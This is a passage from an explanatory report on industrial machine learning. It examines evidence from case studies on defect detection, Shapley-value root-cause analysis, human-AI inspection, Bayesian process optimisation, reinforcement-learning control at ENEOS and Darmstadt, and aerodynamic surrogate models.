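A test on real parts gave similarly uneven results. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 anomaly detectors tried on small, reflective metal parts for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The images fell into three groups with different colouring. The researchers trained each model on about 300 images of good parts per group and scored it by averaging its F1 for good parts and for defective ones. CFlow scored 0.86 on one group and 0.17 on another. PatchCore had the best score on one group, 0.82, but scored 0.50 on another. When the team pooled all the images, the best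 score was 0.77. The test sets were small, with only ten defective images in one group, so a few parts could change the ranking. Still, a plant that picked its model using only one group could easily have chosen badly.

The training images may cause some of the trouble. If inspectors missed a gouge and labeled the part "good", the model learns that gouges are normal. Szklarzewski and colleagues therefore ran the models on the images they were trained on and listed every image that at least six models flagged, so that experts could recheck it.

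The tests also use a different mix of good and defective parts than production does. Defects appeared in 79% of the test images in the wafer competition and in about 30% of those in the Los Alamos test, although inspectors had rejected only 9% of the parts originally photographed. As with maintenance alarms, a larger share of the alarms would be false in a plant where defects are rarer.

At Los Alamos, inspectors still decide what happens to each part. They used to look at each image in a viewer and type their decisions into a spreadsheet. In the new software, the model suggests suspicious regions, and an inspector accepts, rejects or redraws them. The software saves the inspector's decisions for retraining the model.

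### From a defect to its cause

An inspection model can show that a chip is bad, but not which of several hundred production steps spoiled it. To find possible causes, engineers can train a model to predict quality from process records, such as pressures, gas flows and the machine used at each step. They then work out which inputs most affect its predictions.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are a popular way to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model's yield predictions average 80%, but it predicts only 66% for a batch that went through machine B at high pressure. Knowing only about machine B would lower the expected prediction from 80% to 74%. Knowing only about the pressure would lower it to 78%. If we count the machine first, it accounts for 6 points and the pressure for the other 8. If we count the pressure first, it accounts for 2 points and the machine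 for 12. The Shapley value is the average over both orders: −9 points for the machine and −5 for the pressure, which add up to the 14-point shortfall.

For a model with N inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

The sum is over every possible group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The number of groups doubles with each added input, so calculating the sum directly is impractical for thousands of inputs. Fast methods exist for some models, including those built from decision trees.

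The 9 points describe the model's prediction, and machine B may not be the cause. Planners may send it the most difficult wafers, or it may run mostly at night with a less experienced crew. If the records leave this out, the model will attribute the effect to the machine, and moving batches elsewhere will not help. Shapley values also cannot reveal a problem that never varies. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) gives the example of an oven that is always too hot. Every batch is affected equally, so the data contain no better temperature to compare with.

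Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, raise two further objections. Shapley values depend on an arbitrary reference point, such as the average batch in the example above. The usual methods also take little account of the order of the steps, although an early step can limit what later ones can achieve. Idé and Miyaguchi instead estimate, before and after each step, the lowest defect density the wafer could still reach if it took the best possible route from there. If that density rises after a step, they attribute defects to that step. This deals with both objections, but the estimates still come from past records, so an engineer would need to change the step to confirm that it is the cause.

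### The semiconductor experiment

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel did make such a change, at what was then a Hitachi ABB Power Grids factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. They had records of 1,197 batches of a transistor chip, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements from 200 production steps. To keep the real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100; on this scale, the average was 82.1.

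The team trained a model made of many small decision trees on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its typical error was 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the average and 7.5 for the best linear model. For each production step, the team added up the average sizes of its measurements' Shapley values. Most steps hardly mattered, but the two largest totals were 4.18 points for an implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon, and 2.30 for an etching step, which removes material.

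Hitachi ABB agreed to test two changes the team recommended, using the best machine for implantation and the best for etching. The engineers could not set the measurements in these steps directly, but they could choose which machine did the work. To compare the machines, the team averaged the Shapley values of the batches each had processed. One of the three implantation machines averaged +2.4 points, against −11.4 and −13.4 for the others. The best of the four etching machines averaged +1.6 and the worst −13.5.

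To test the advice, the company split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six, with 372 chips in each group. It treated all the wafers identically except at the two steps.

| Group | Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | Worst-rated | Worst-rated | 38.2 |
| 2 | Recommended | Worst-rated | 50.6 |
| 3 | Worst-rated | Recommended | 85.7 |
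| 4 | Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine produced nearly all of the gain. Engineers suggested that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers, and that the poor implantation machines shed particles onto them. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only six wafers, all from one batch. But the experiment is good evidence of a real cause, because the gap between groups 1 and 3 is so large and scratching is such a plausible explanation.

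The reported 21.7% reduction in yield loss compares group 4 with the average of the historical batches, not with the control group. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, a report on the research for general readers, instead says that defects fell by "over 50 percent in one experiment" and that the control group's error rate was four times that of group 4.

The rescaled yields can largely reconcile these figures. If the best historical batch, which scored 100, had almost no bad chips, then the average historical batch lost 17.9 points, the control group 61.8 and group 4 14.0. Group 4's loss was then 22% below the historical average and 77% below the control group's. The 77% figure fits both of the ETH Board's claims, although "over 50 percent" may instead refer to the later rollout described below. The comparison with the control group is misleading for a manager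 who wants to know how much the method would improve normal production, because the company deliberately sent that group through the worst-rated machines.

Even the 21.7% is an unreliable estimate of the gain. About half of the historical batches scored above 85.5, so group 4's 86.0 was ordinary. The standard deviation across batches was 12.3 points, so a difference of 3.9 points from the average could easily be chance. Most batches had probably already gone through the recommended machines, since the average Shapley values for those machines are close to zero. If so, the benefit would come mainly from preventing occasional bad batches, which a test on one batch cannot measure well.

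After the experiment, the company applied the method to another chip with unusually low yield. The model identified two etching steps that the company's usual tools had not, and engineers changed both. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. This is encouraging because it happened in regular production, but it is another before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the company had picked the chip for its poor yield.

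How much a 21.7% reduction in yield loss raises output depends on how much the plant was losing. If it was losing 5% of its chips, the reduction brings the loss down to about 3.9%. The number of good chips per 100 then rises from 95 to about 96.09, an increase of only 1.1%. If the plant was losing 20%, good output rises by 5.4%. The percentage reduction in yield loss is larger than the percentage increase in good output unless the plant was losing at least half of what it made.

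Value added can rise by a larger percentage than output because the extra chips need no extra materials. If the hypothetical plant with $40 million in shipments and $15 million in value added could sell the extra chips at the same price, it would ship about $457,000 more, and its value added per worker would rise by about 3%.

### Inspectors working with AI

Many plants leave the final decision to a person, so a good model helps only if people use it well. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They published their hypotheses in advance, then ran the experiment in 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each of 48 workers judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and were told that a score below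 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Average time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

The heatmap made the workers much more accurate without slowing them down. It helped them reject the AI's mistakes and accept its correct predictions. Workers with only the score overruled correct predictions 3.6 times as often as workers with the heatmap.

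The last column shows that workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, and those with heatmaps were barely better than the AI on average. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score by itself helped or hurt. Two of the researchers, Senoner and Bernhard Kratzwald, founded EthonAI to sell AI for quality management, so a replication by others would be valuable.

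Heatmaps can also mislead. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 volunteers looked for a faulty bar in pictures of a mould holding 81 bars. They always saw a verdict from a fake AI, and in half of each experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers made the verdict wrong in some trials, and in others they put the box on a sound bar instead of the faulty one.

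Overall, the boxes helped. In the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see, the average decision time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. But misplaced boxes made people miss more faults. When the box marked the real fault, people missed 1.9% of the faults, compared with 32.7% without a box. When it marked the wrong bar, they missed 54.1%, compared with 29.3%. Eye tracking suggests this was because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced. They looked at the real fault in only 54% of those trials, down from 75%.

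The two studies are compatible. In the chocolate experiment, correct boxes prevented about 31 misses per 100 faults, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. If people kept behaving this way, boxes would reduce total misses as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. The Siemens AI was far more accurate than that, and its users were experienced workers who knew the products. The danger is greatest with a new type of defect, because the model may highlight the wrong place and draw the inspector's attention away from a fault that only a person would have caught.

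## How does machine learning set and control a production process?

Machine learning can help run a production process as well as inspect its products and machines. It can estimate a quantity that takes too long to measure, such as the purity of a chemical. It can search for good settings before production starts, such as the gas flows for etching a new chip. It can also adjust settings continuously while the process runs, as the learned controller for the Swedish forge is meant to do. A bad adjustment on a running line affects the product immediately, whereas a laboratory can check a doubtful estimate and a bad trial setting spoils only a few test pieces.

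### Learned sensors

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter components leave at the top. Its thermometers and pressure gauges give new readings every few seconds, but measuring purity often means sending a sample to a laboratory, which may take hours. A machine learning model, usually called a soft sensor, estimates the purity from the temperature and pressure readings.

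Ashesh and Cheruvullil, of the engineering company KBR, describe a sensor of this kind for the product at the top of a column. To build one, engineers match each past laboratory result with the temperatures, pressures and flows when the sample was taken, then train a model on these pairs. The model can then produce a new estimate from each new set of readings.

*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) gives an example of how a plant can use the estimate. Vapour condenses at the top of a column, and some of the liquid flows back down while the rest is drawn off as product. The reflux ratio is the amount returned divided by the amount drawn off. A higher ratio makes the product purer but takes more heat. If customers require 99.5% purity and the laboratory reports only twice a shift, operators may aim for 99.8% to be safe. With a reliable live estimate, they could lower the ratio to aim closer to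 99.5% and use less steam.

The estimate can go wrong when the raw material changes, because the same temperature may then correspond to a different purity. So a plant still needs laboratory samples to correct the model, though perhaps fewer.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find good settings when each test is expensive. It works in a loop:

1. Test a few settings and record the results.
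2. Fit a model that predicts the result of every untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Calculate how useful a test of each setting would be, and run the most useful one.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the settings are good enough or the money runs out.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. The simplest case has one past test. Suppose that before the test the model expected a result of m, with a standard deviation of s, and that the test gave y. For another setting, whose result has a correlation of r with the tested one, the new prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are

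μ = m + r(y − m) and σ = s√(1 − r²).

Near the tested setting, r is close to 1, so the prediction is close to y and fairly certain. Far from it, r is close to 0, so the test has almost no effect on the prediction or its uncertainty.

A common measure of a test's usefulness is its expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the test would beat the best result so far, f*, if a worse result counts as zero:

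EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose an engineer is choosing a furnace temperature and expects a yield of 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A first test at 850°C yields 90%.

| Next temperature | Correlation with 850°C | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
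|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860°C | 0.97 | 89.9% | 1.2 points | 0.41 points |
| 900°C | 0.50 | 87.5% | 4.3 points | 0.76 points |
| 1,000°C | 0 | 85.0% | 5.0 points | 0.42 points |

Of these three, 900°C is the best choice, even though the model predicts a lower yield there than 850°C has already given. The yield at 860°C will almost certainly be close to 90%, so a test there would probably gain little. The yield at 1,000°C is more uncertain, but it would have to be much higher than predicted to beat 90%. If the test at 900°C yields 93%, that becomes the new f*.

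### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned this kind of search into a game. They all work at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma (an electrically charged gas). They could change 11 parameters, such as pressure and gas flows, and had to meet targets for six measurements at once. A simulator calculated the results, because real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable for a fair contest. In the game, each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on actual costs. Only about one in 35,000 random recipes met the target.

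Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They all improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet every target at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them spent $105,000 to finish.

Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms then ran 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes and no prior information about plasmas. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped the others at a cost of $105,000, except for one, which reached the target at $739,000.

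The algorithms did much better when the researchers gave them the best engineer's data up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings chosen by the engineer. With the earliest handover, no algorithm beat the engineer in as many as half of its runs. With the third, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's spending. Later handovers raised the cost again because the engineer's additional recipes cost money but no longer helped the algorithm much.

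A factory would probably save less. The $105,000 comes from one run by one engineer, and the researchers found the best handover point only by trying all five, which nobody developing a real process could do. The game's prices, however, favoured the engineers. They submitted an average of four recipes at a time, which works out at $1,250 each, while the algorithms, after their starting data, submitted one at a time for $2,000.

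In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) searched for good settings on a real laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. Four of the seven researchers work at ASMPT, which supplies equipment to chip makers. The search covered 11 settings for three passes of the laser, and the cuts had to stay within limits on cracks and chipping. The algorithm drew random versions of the model that fitted the data and chose the best settings in each, instead of calculating expected improvement. The table gives the results for production wafers.

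| Settings | Wafers per hour | Met the quality limits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.70 | No |
| Standard settings, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Best settings found during the search | 2.81 | Yes |
| Final model's recommendation | 3.25 | Yes |
| Final model's recommendation, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

The model's recommended settings were 8% faster than the engineer's. The 34% gain that Leeftink and colleagues highlight also needed an engineer's refinements. They tested each set of settings on only one wafer, so the exact figures are uncertain. The search's advantage was that a technician could run it. It saved no time or material, since it took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers.

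The model was less reliable when the researchers asked it for settings that prioritized speed. It recommended settings for 3.34 wafers an hour, but they cracked the corners of 16% of the chips.

### Why experiments on a running line are expensive

Bad cuts do little harm on test wafers, but trials on a running line reduce the output of good parts. Suppose a line makes 100 parts an hour and its present settings yield 90%. Each trial takes two hours, and the average yield during trials is 80%, so a trial loses 20 good parts and 30 trials lose 600. If the search finds settings that yield 92%, the line gains two good parts an hour and needs 300 hours to make up the loss. A plant that switches to a new product every week would change products before recovering the lost parts.

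Some experiments are also dangerous. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) distinguishes a search that ends with acceptable settings from safe exploration, in which every setting tried must meet the safety requirements with high confidence. Much of the earlier work in manufacturing, including searches for better turning and grinding settings, aimed only for acceptable final settings. However, a safe exploration algorithm that stays close to known settings may never reach much better ones further away.

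### Controlling a process as it runs

Continuous control needs an objective and limits. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the problem in roughly this form:

minimise the expected value of Σ c(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁), with uₜ in the allowed range and P(xₜ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here xₜ is the state of the process at step t, such as its temperature and pressure, and uₜ is the action, such as a valve position. The cost c might be the squared distance from the target temperature plus the price of the energy used. The last condition limits the probability of leaving the safe region to at most δ at each step. Bloor and colleagues warn that standard methods for reinforcement learning with limits only keep violations low on average over many runs. That isn't safe enough for a vessel that could burst during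 a single run.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are much simpler, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller looks at the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement, and sets

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to errors that have persisted and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants that weight these terms. PID control works well for a process that stays near one operating point, but it can't directly enforce a limit such as a maximum reactor temperature.

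Model predictive control uses a model of the process to predict what different sequences of actions would do over the next few minutes or hours. An optimiser picks the sequence that best meets the control objective while staying within the process's limits, and the controller carries out only the first action. It then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The model can come from physics, data or both, so model predictive control does not have to involve machine learning.

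Fallmann, Stanger and colleagues (2025) used model predictive control to plan the operation of a food factory's heat pumps and heat storage 24 hours ahead (*Experimental validation of mixed-integer Model Predictive Control for energy management*). Over 14 days of normal operation, efficiency on the heating side rose by 8%, and equipment switched on and off 36% less often per unit of energy delivered.

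Evidence from a controller's own forecasts is much weaker. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a predictive controller for a process that must deliver material at a set moisture level. On 16 past production batches, the predicted moisture stayed much closer to the target than the actual moisture had. But the controller never operated the valves, and the predictions came from its own model, so the improvement may not exist if that model is wrong about how moisture responds to a valve.

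### Reinforcement learning at ENEOS Materials

Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation in advance, usually in a simulation, and produces a rule that links each state of the process to an action. The best-known industrial case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm together in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022).

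Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Reinforcement learning took over this job, which conventional controllers had not managed. ENEOS chose the task for that reason and left PID control in place where it already worked.

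The companies built a simulator from plant data and trained the model on it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the algorithm usually learned stable operation within as few as 30 trial cycles in simulators and small installations. At ENEOS, operators then spent six months reviewing the model's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The model began controlling the valves itself only after this review. Fixed rules limit its actions, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can turn the model off.

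The first test of direct control ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the model ran for about another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and the related CO₂ emissions were 40% lower than under manual control, but according to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not all the steam the column uses. By 2026 the system had been running for more than four years.

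The long period of use is good evidence that the system is stable, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller that caused trouble. The size of the saving is less certain, because ENEOS and Yokogawa measured it themselves and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The saving was also measured against manual control, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with a well-designed predictive controller.

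The two companies' accounts also differ on how well the model works after changes to the plant. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Unless the announcement refers to a later shutdown, developers updated the model for use in the modified plant.

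### Tests against conventional control

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The factory's heating network has a boiler, heat storage and two gas engines that produce both heat and electricity. The researchers compared a reinforcement-learning controller with the factory's fixed rules, first for 90 simulated days and then for three days on the real system.

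| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. On the real system it cost slightly more than the fixed rules and often supplied heat that was too cool, although its emissions were a little lower. This happened even though the team had calibrated the simulator with real data, and its totals for electricity and gas over two days were within about 6% of the measurements. The controller had no forecasts of energy prices, which limited its ability to run the engines when electricity was expensive. Instead, it kept switching the storage between charging and discharging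 and never used the second engine. The test lasted only three days and the two real runs started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may mean little, but these limitations are less likely to explain the larger temperature shortfall.

If a simulator is inaccurate, a controller can instead learn from a plant's past records. But these contain only the actions that operators or earlier controllers took. The learned model may wrongly predict that an untried action will work well, and it can't correct the error by trying the action. Conservative methods therefore assume that untried actions will work badly. Bloor and colleagues also point out a problem with testing such a controller on old data. Most industrial controllers always respond the same way to the same state, so the records don't show what a different response would have done.

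Even in simulation, conventional control can perform as well as reinforcement learning. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to find good parameters for a simulated industrial process, then gave them to a tuned PID controller. The PID controller matched the best learned agent's performance and was more reliable. This suggests that reinforcement learning may sometimes be more useful for designing a controller than for controlling the process directly.

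Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, propose a way to check whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. They simulate an ordinary predictive controller and an ideal one that knows every future disturbance. If these have costs C and C*, the possible gain is the average of 1 − C*/C. For example, if C is 100 and C* is 97, learning could save at most 3%, so an engineer can skip it. If the gap is large, a second test checks whether the errors of the controller's model follow a pattern that an algorithm could learn or are pure noise. On several benchmarks, the test correctly identified problems where reinforcement learning brought no measurable gain, up to 21 times faster than training an agent.

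Other teams have put learned controllers on working equipment. *Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production* (2025) reports that one changed the width of rubber film on an operating tyre-material line without significant overshoot. This shows that the controller can follow a target, but a good PID controller can often do that too. Patel (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry*, describes a system at the oil company Saudi Aramco that learned to balance production against energy use in a unit that separates natural gas liquids, and adjusted that balance when prices changed. Patel's account is a conference abstract and gives no figure for the gain. Bloor and colleagues conclude that industrial use still lags behind success in simulation. They expect reinforcement learning to work best when it chooses targets for conventional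 controllers, at least in processes that engineers understand well.

### Saving energy, making more and scheduling

Many of these results are savings rather than increases in output. ENEOS used less steam, and Fallmann's food plant used its energy more efficiently. In the Lam Research game, the saving was in development costs, which a plant pays once per process. The laser settings, by contrast, let a machine process more wafers an hour, but the factory ships more chips only if the rest of the line can keep up.

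A saving on energy still raises labour productivity, just as a saving on steel does. Suppose the hypothetical plant with $15 million in value added spends $2 million a year on energy. An 8% rise in plant-wide energy efficiency would cut the energy bill by about $148,000 and raise value added by 1%. The plant would get about the same benefit from making and selling 1% more goods with 1% more inputs. So a large percentage saving on energy can be worth only a small increase in output, unless energy is a large share of the plant's costs. Automatic control can also free operators for other work, but that raises output per worker only if the plant then produces more or needs fewer people.

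Scheduling, which means deciding which job goes to which machine and when, can raise output without changing any machine's settings. Suppose a paint line has two white jobs and two black ones. Changing from white to black takes 10 minutes and changing back takes an hour. Alternating the colours, starting with white, takes 80 minutes of changeovers, but doing both white jobs first takes only 10. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of jobs, and there are more than 3.6 million ways to order ten jobs on one machine. Conventional optimisation software can search for a good order. Machine learning can help by predicting how long jobs will take or by learning a rule for choosing the next one.

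Real schedules also have to allow for maintenance and energy. *Energy-Aware Integrated Proactive Maintenance Planning and Production Scheduling* (2026) simulates a battery-pack line whose seven machines use more energy per unit as their condition worsens. Postponing maintenance keeps a machine available now but makes each later unit more expensive to produce.

Sometimes the aim is only to lower the electricity bill. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Tariff-Aware Load Shifting in Energy-Intensive Manufacturing* uses past hourly meter readings from a quicklime plant in Colombia to study moving electricity use to cheaper hours. The plant would make the same amount of lime and pay less for its power, provided that its workers and equipment could follow the new schedule.

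## How is machine learning used to design products and built into them?

Engineers also use machine learning to compare product designs before anyone builds them. Some finished products, including medical devices, contain machine learning models.

### From a drawing to a prototype

To lower the air resistance, or drag, of a new car, engineers draw a body in computer-aided design (CAD) software, simulate the air flowing around it, change the shape and simulate it again. Once a design looks good enough, they build a prototype and test it in a wind tunnel. If it does badly, they go back and change the design. According to *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026), engineers evaluate hundreds of shapes before settling on one.

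The simulations take much of the time. Each one divides the air around the car into millions of small cells and calculates the flow through them. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that one simulation of a road car takes 40 hours. Preparing the grid of cells can also require hours of manual repair.

A surrogate model learns from finished simulations to predict the result for a new shape. Engineers typically build and use one in five steps:

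1. Choose which dimensions may vary, such as the car's length or the slope of its rear window, and set a range for each.
2. Simulate a few hundred combinations from across those ranges.
3. Train a neural network to predict the pressure and friction at each point on the surface from the shape.
4. Test the network on simulations it has not seen.
5. Search for a better shape using the network, then run a full simulation of the best candidates.

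The predicted pressures and frictions add up to the drag. If the surface consists of small patches, each with area A, pressure p and friction τ per unit of area, then

drag = Σ (p n + τ) · e × A

where n points straight into the surface and e is the direction of the wind. The engineer therefore gets a map of where the drag arises as well as the total.

Leibovici and colleagues searched for better versions of the Ahmed body, a box with a rounded front and a slanted back that researchers use as a simple stand-in for a car. They trained their surrogate on 400 simulations, then looked for the six dimensions x that

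minimise D(x), with V(x) ≥ V₀ and L(x) ≤ 0.05.

Here D is the drag, V the enclosed volume, V₀ the smallest volume allowed and L the lift. Software can calculate how a small change in each dimension would change the network's prediction, so the search can move step by step towards lower drag. For various values of V₀, the search found shapes with 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best of the 500 shapes in the data set that met the same limits. The team then simulated the new shapes and found that the predicted drag was within 2.2% of the simulated value for every shape.

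The surrogate worked on this problem, but a carmaker should not expect 20% less drag. The 500 shapes were sampled from a range of dimensions, whereas engineers have already refined the shape of a modern car. The Ahmed body also has no wheels or mirrors.

### Topology optimisation and shape generators

Topology optimisation starts from a block of space instead of a finished shape. An engineer specifies the loads, the supports and how much material the part may contain. The software divides the block into small elements and gives each a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then looks for the densities that

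minimise FᵀU(x), with Σ vᵢxᵢ ≤ V

where F is the loads, U(x) is how far the part moves under them, vᵢ is the volume of element i and V is the material allowed. A lower FᵀU means a stiffer part. After each structural simulation, the software moves material to where it adds the most stiffness, which can leave holes that nobody drew. The search on the Ahmed body could not have made a hole, because it could change only six dimensions of a fixed shape.

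Topology optimisation does not learn from past designs, so by itself it is not machine learning. A surrogate model can speed it up by replacing some of the simulations.

Other models do learn to generate shapes from examples. Leibovici and colleagues mention a language model that developers retrained to turn a text description into the surfaces of a CAD drawing. Such a model may produce a plausible bracket without calculating whether it will hold the load, so engineers still need to simulate the bracket. The term "generative design" can cover both these models and topology optimisation.

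### When a surrogate saves computing time

Suppose one simulation takes 10 hours and a surrogate needs 500 of them for training. Those simulations take 5,000 hours of computing. Even if training and predictions take almost no time, the surrogate saves computing only after engineers have used it on more than 500 further designs that they would otherwise have simulated. If they also run full simulations of the 20 best designs, that threshold rises to 520.

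The Ahmed-body surrogate has a similar break-even point. Its 400 training simulations took 48 hours each, or 19,200 hours in total. Training took another 17 hours on eight processors, and each prediction takes 75 seconds. The surrogate therefore saves time after just over 400 designs, or just over 500 if we include the 100 simulations used for tuning and testing.

A surrogate saves only the simulations that engineers would otherwise have run. If they would have stopped at 200, a surrogate that evaluates 10,000 shapes saves at most 200 simulations. Bayesian optimisation might find a good shape after a few dozen simulations if only a few dimensions vary. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) notes that older surrogates, such as the Gaussian processes used in Bayesian optimisation, still work well when there are few variables and few simulations,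 but handle complex shapes poorly.

A surrogate can be worthwhile even if it saves no computing. A company can run the training simulations in parallel before a project begins, and its engineers then get answers within minutes instead of waiting two days for each one.

### Accuracy and speed

Leibovici and colleagues also tested their method on more complicated shapes. The road-car simulations are among the most detailed that carmakers use.

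| Shape | Training simulations | Error in surface pressure | Time per simulation | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed body | 400 | 2.7% | 48 hours | 75 seconds |
| Windsor body (a box with a square back) | 210 | 6.8% | 28 hours | About 6 minutes |
| DrivAer road car | 400 | 4.0% | 40 hours | About 49 minutes |

For the road car, the surrogate model makes a prediction in less than three minutes, about 900 times as fast as the simulation. But converting the CAD file takes another 47 minutes, so the whole process is about 50 times as fast. The simulations and the surrogate ran on different hardware, so these ratios compare waiting times, not the amount of computing.

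*Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), by a team from IBM and the race-car maker Dallara, deals with a race car, whose thin wings and flaps are harder to model. The team used 625 simulations of a simplified Le Mans prototype, covering six driving conditions on straights and in corners. Their best model had an average error of 0.6% for drag and 0.7% for downforce, which presses the car onto the track.

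Dallara decided in advance how accurate the surrogate needed to be. Its errors were small enough for exploring ideas on all 20 parts of the car and for replacing a simulation on 18 of them. Dallara keeps the thresholds secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

The team then used the surrogate to choose the angle of the rear diffuser, a sloping section under the back of the car. Drag kept rising with the angle, but downforce levelled off at about 2 degrees, so the best compromise was between 1 and 2 degrees. Testing the whole range took seconds with the surrogate, but would have taken tens of thousands of core-hours with the simulations (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

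Both studies show that surrogate models can reproduce simulation results well. Neither reports a physical test of a new design or a product that reached manufacture, so they don't show that customers have received better cars.

### Outside the training data

A surrogate can fail badly on shapes unlike those it learned from. Nerrise and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, took five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of one type of road car and tested them on four other data sets. They measured the relative error in surface pressure, where 0 is perfect and a model that predicts zero pressure everywhere scores 1.

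On the original type of car, the errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. On the other data sets, they ranged from 0.58 to 2.04, and nine of the 20 errors were above 1, which means that predicting zero pressure would have been more accurate. The shapes were only part of the problem, because the data sets also came from different simulation programs and used different wind speeds and turbulence models.

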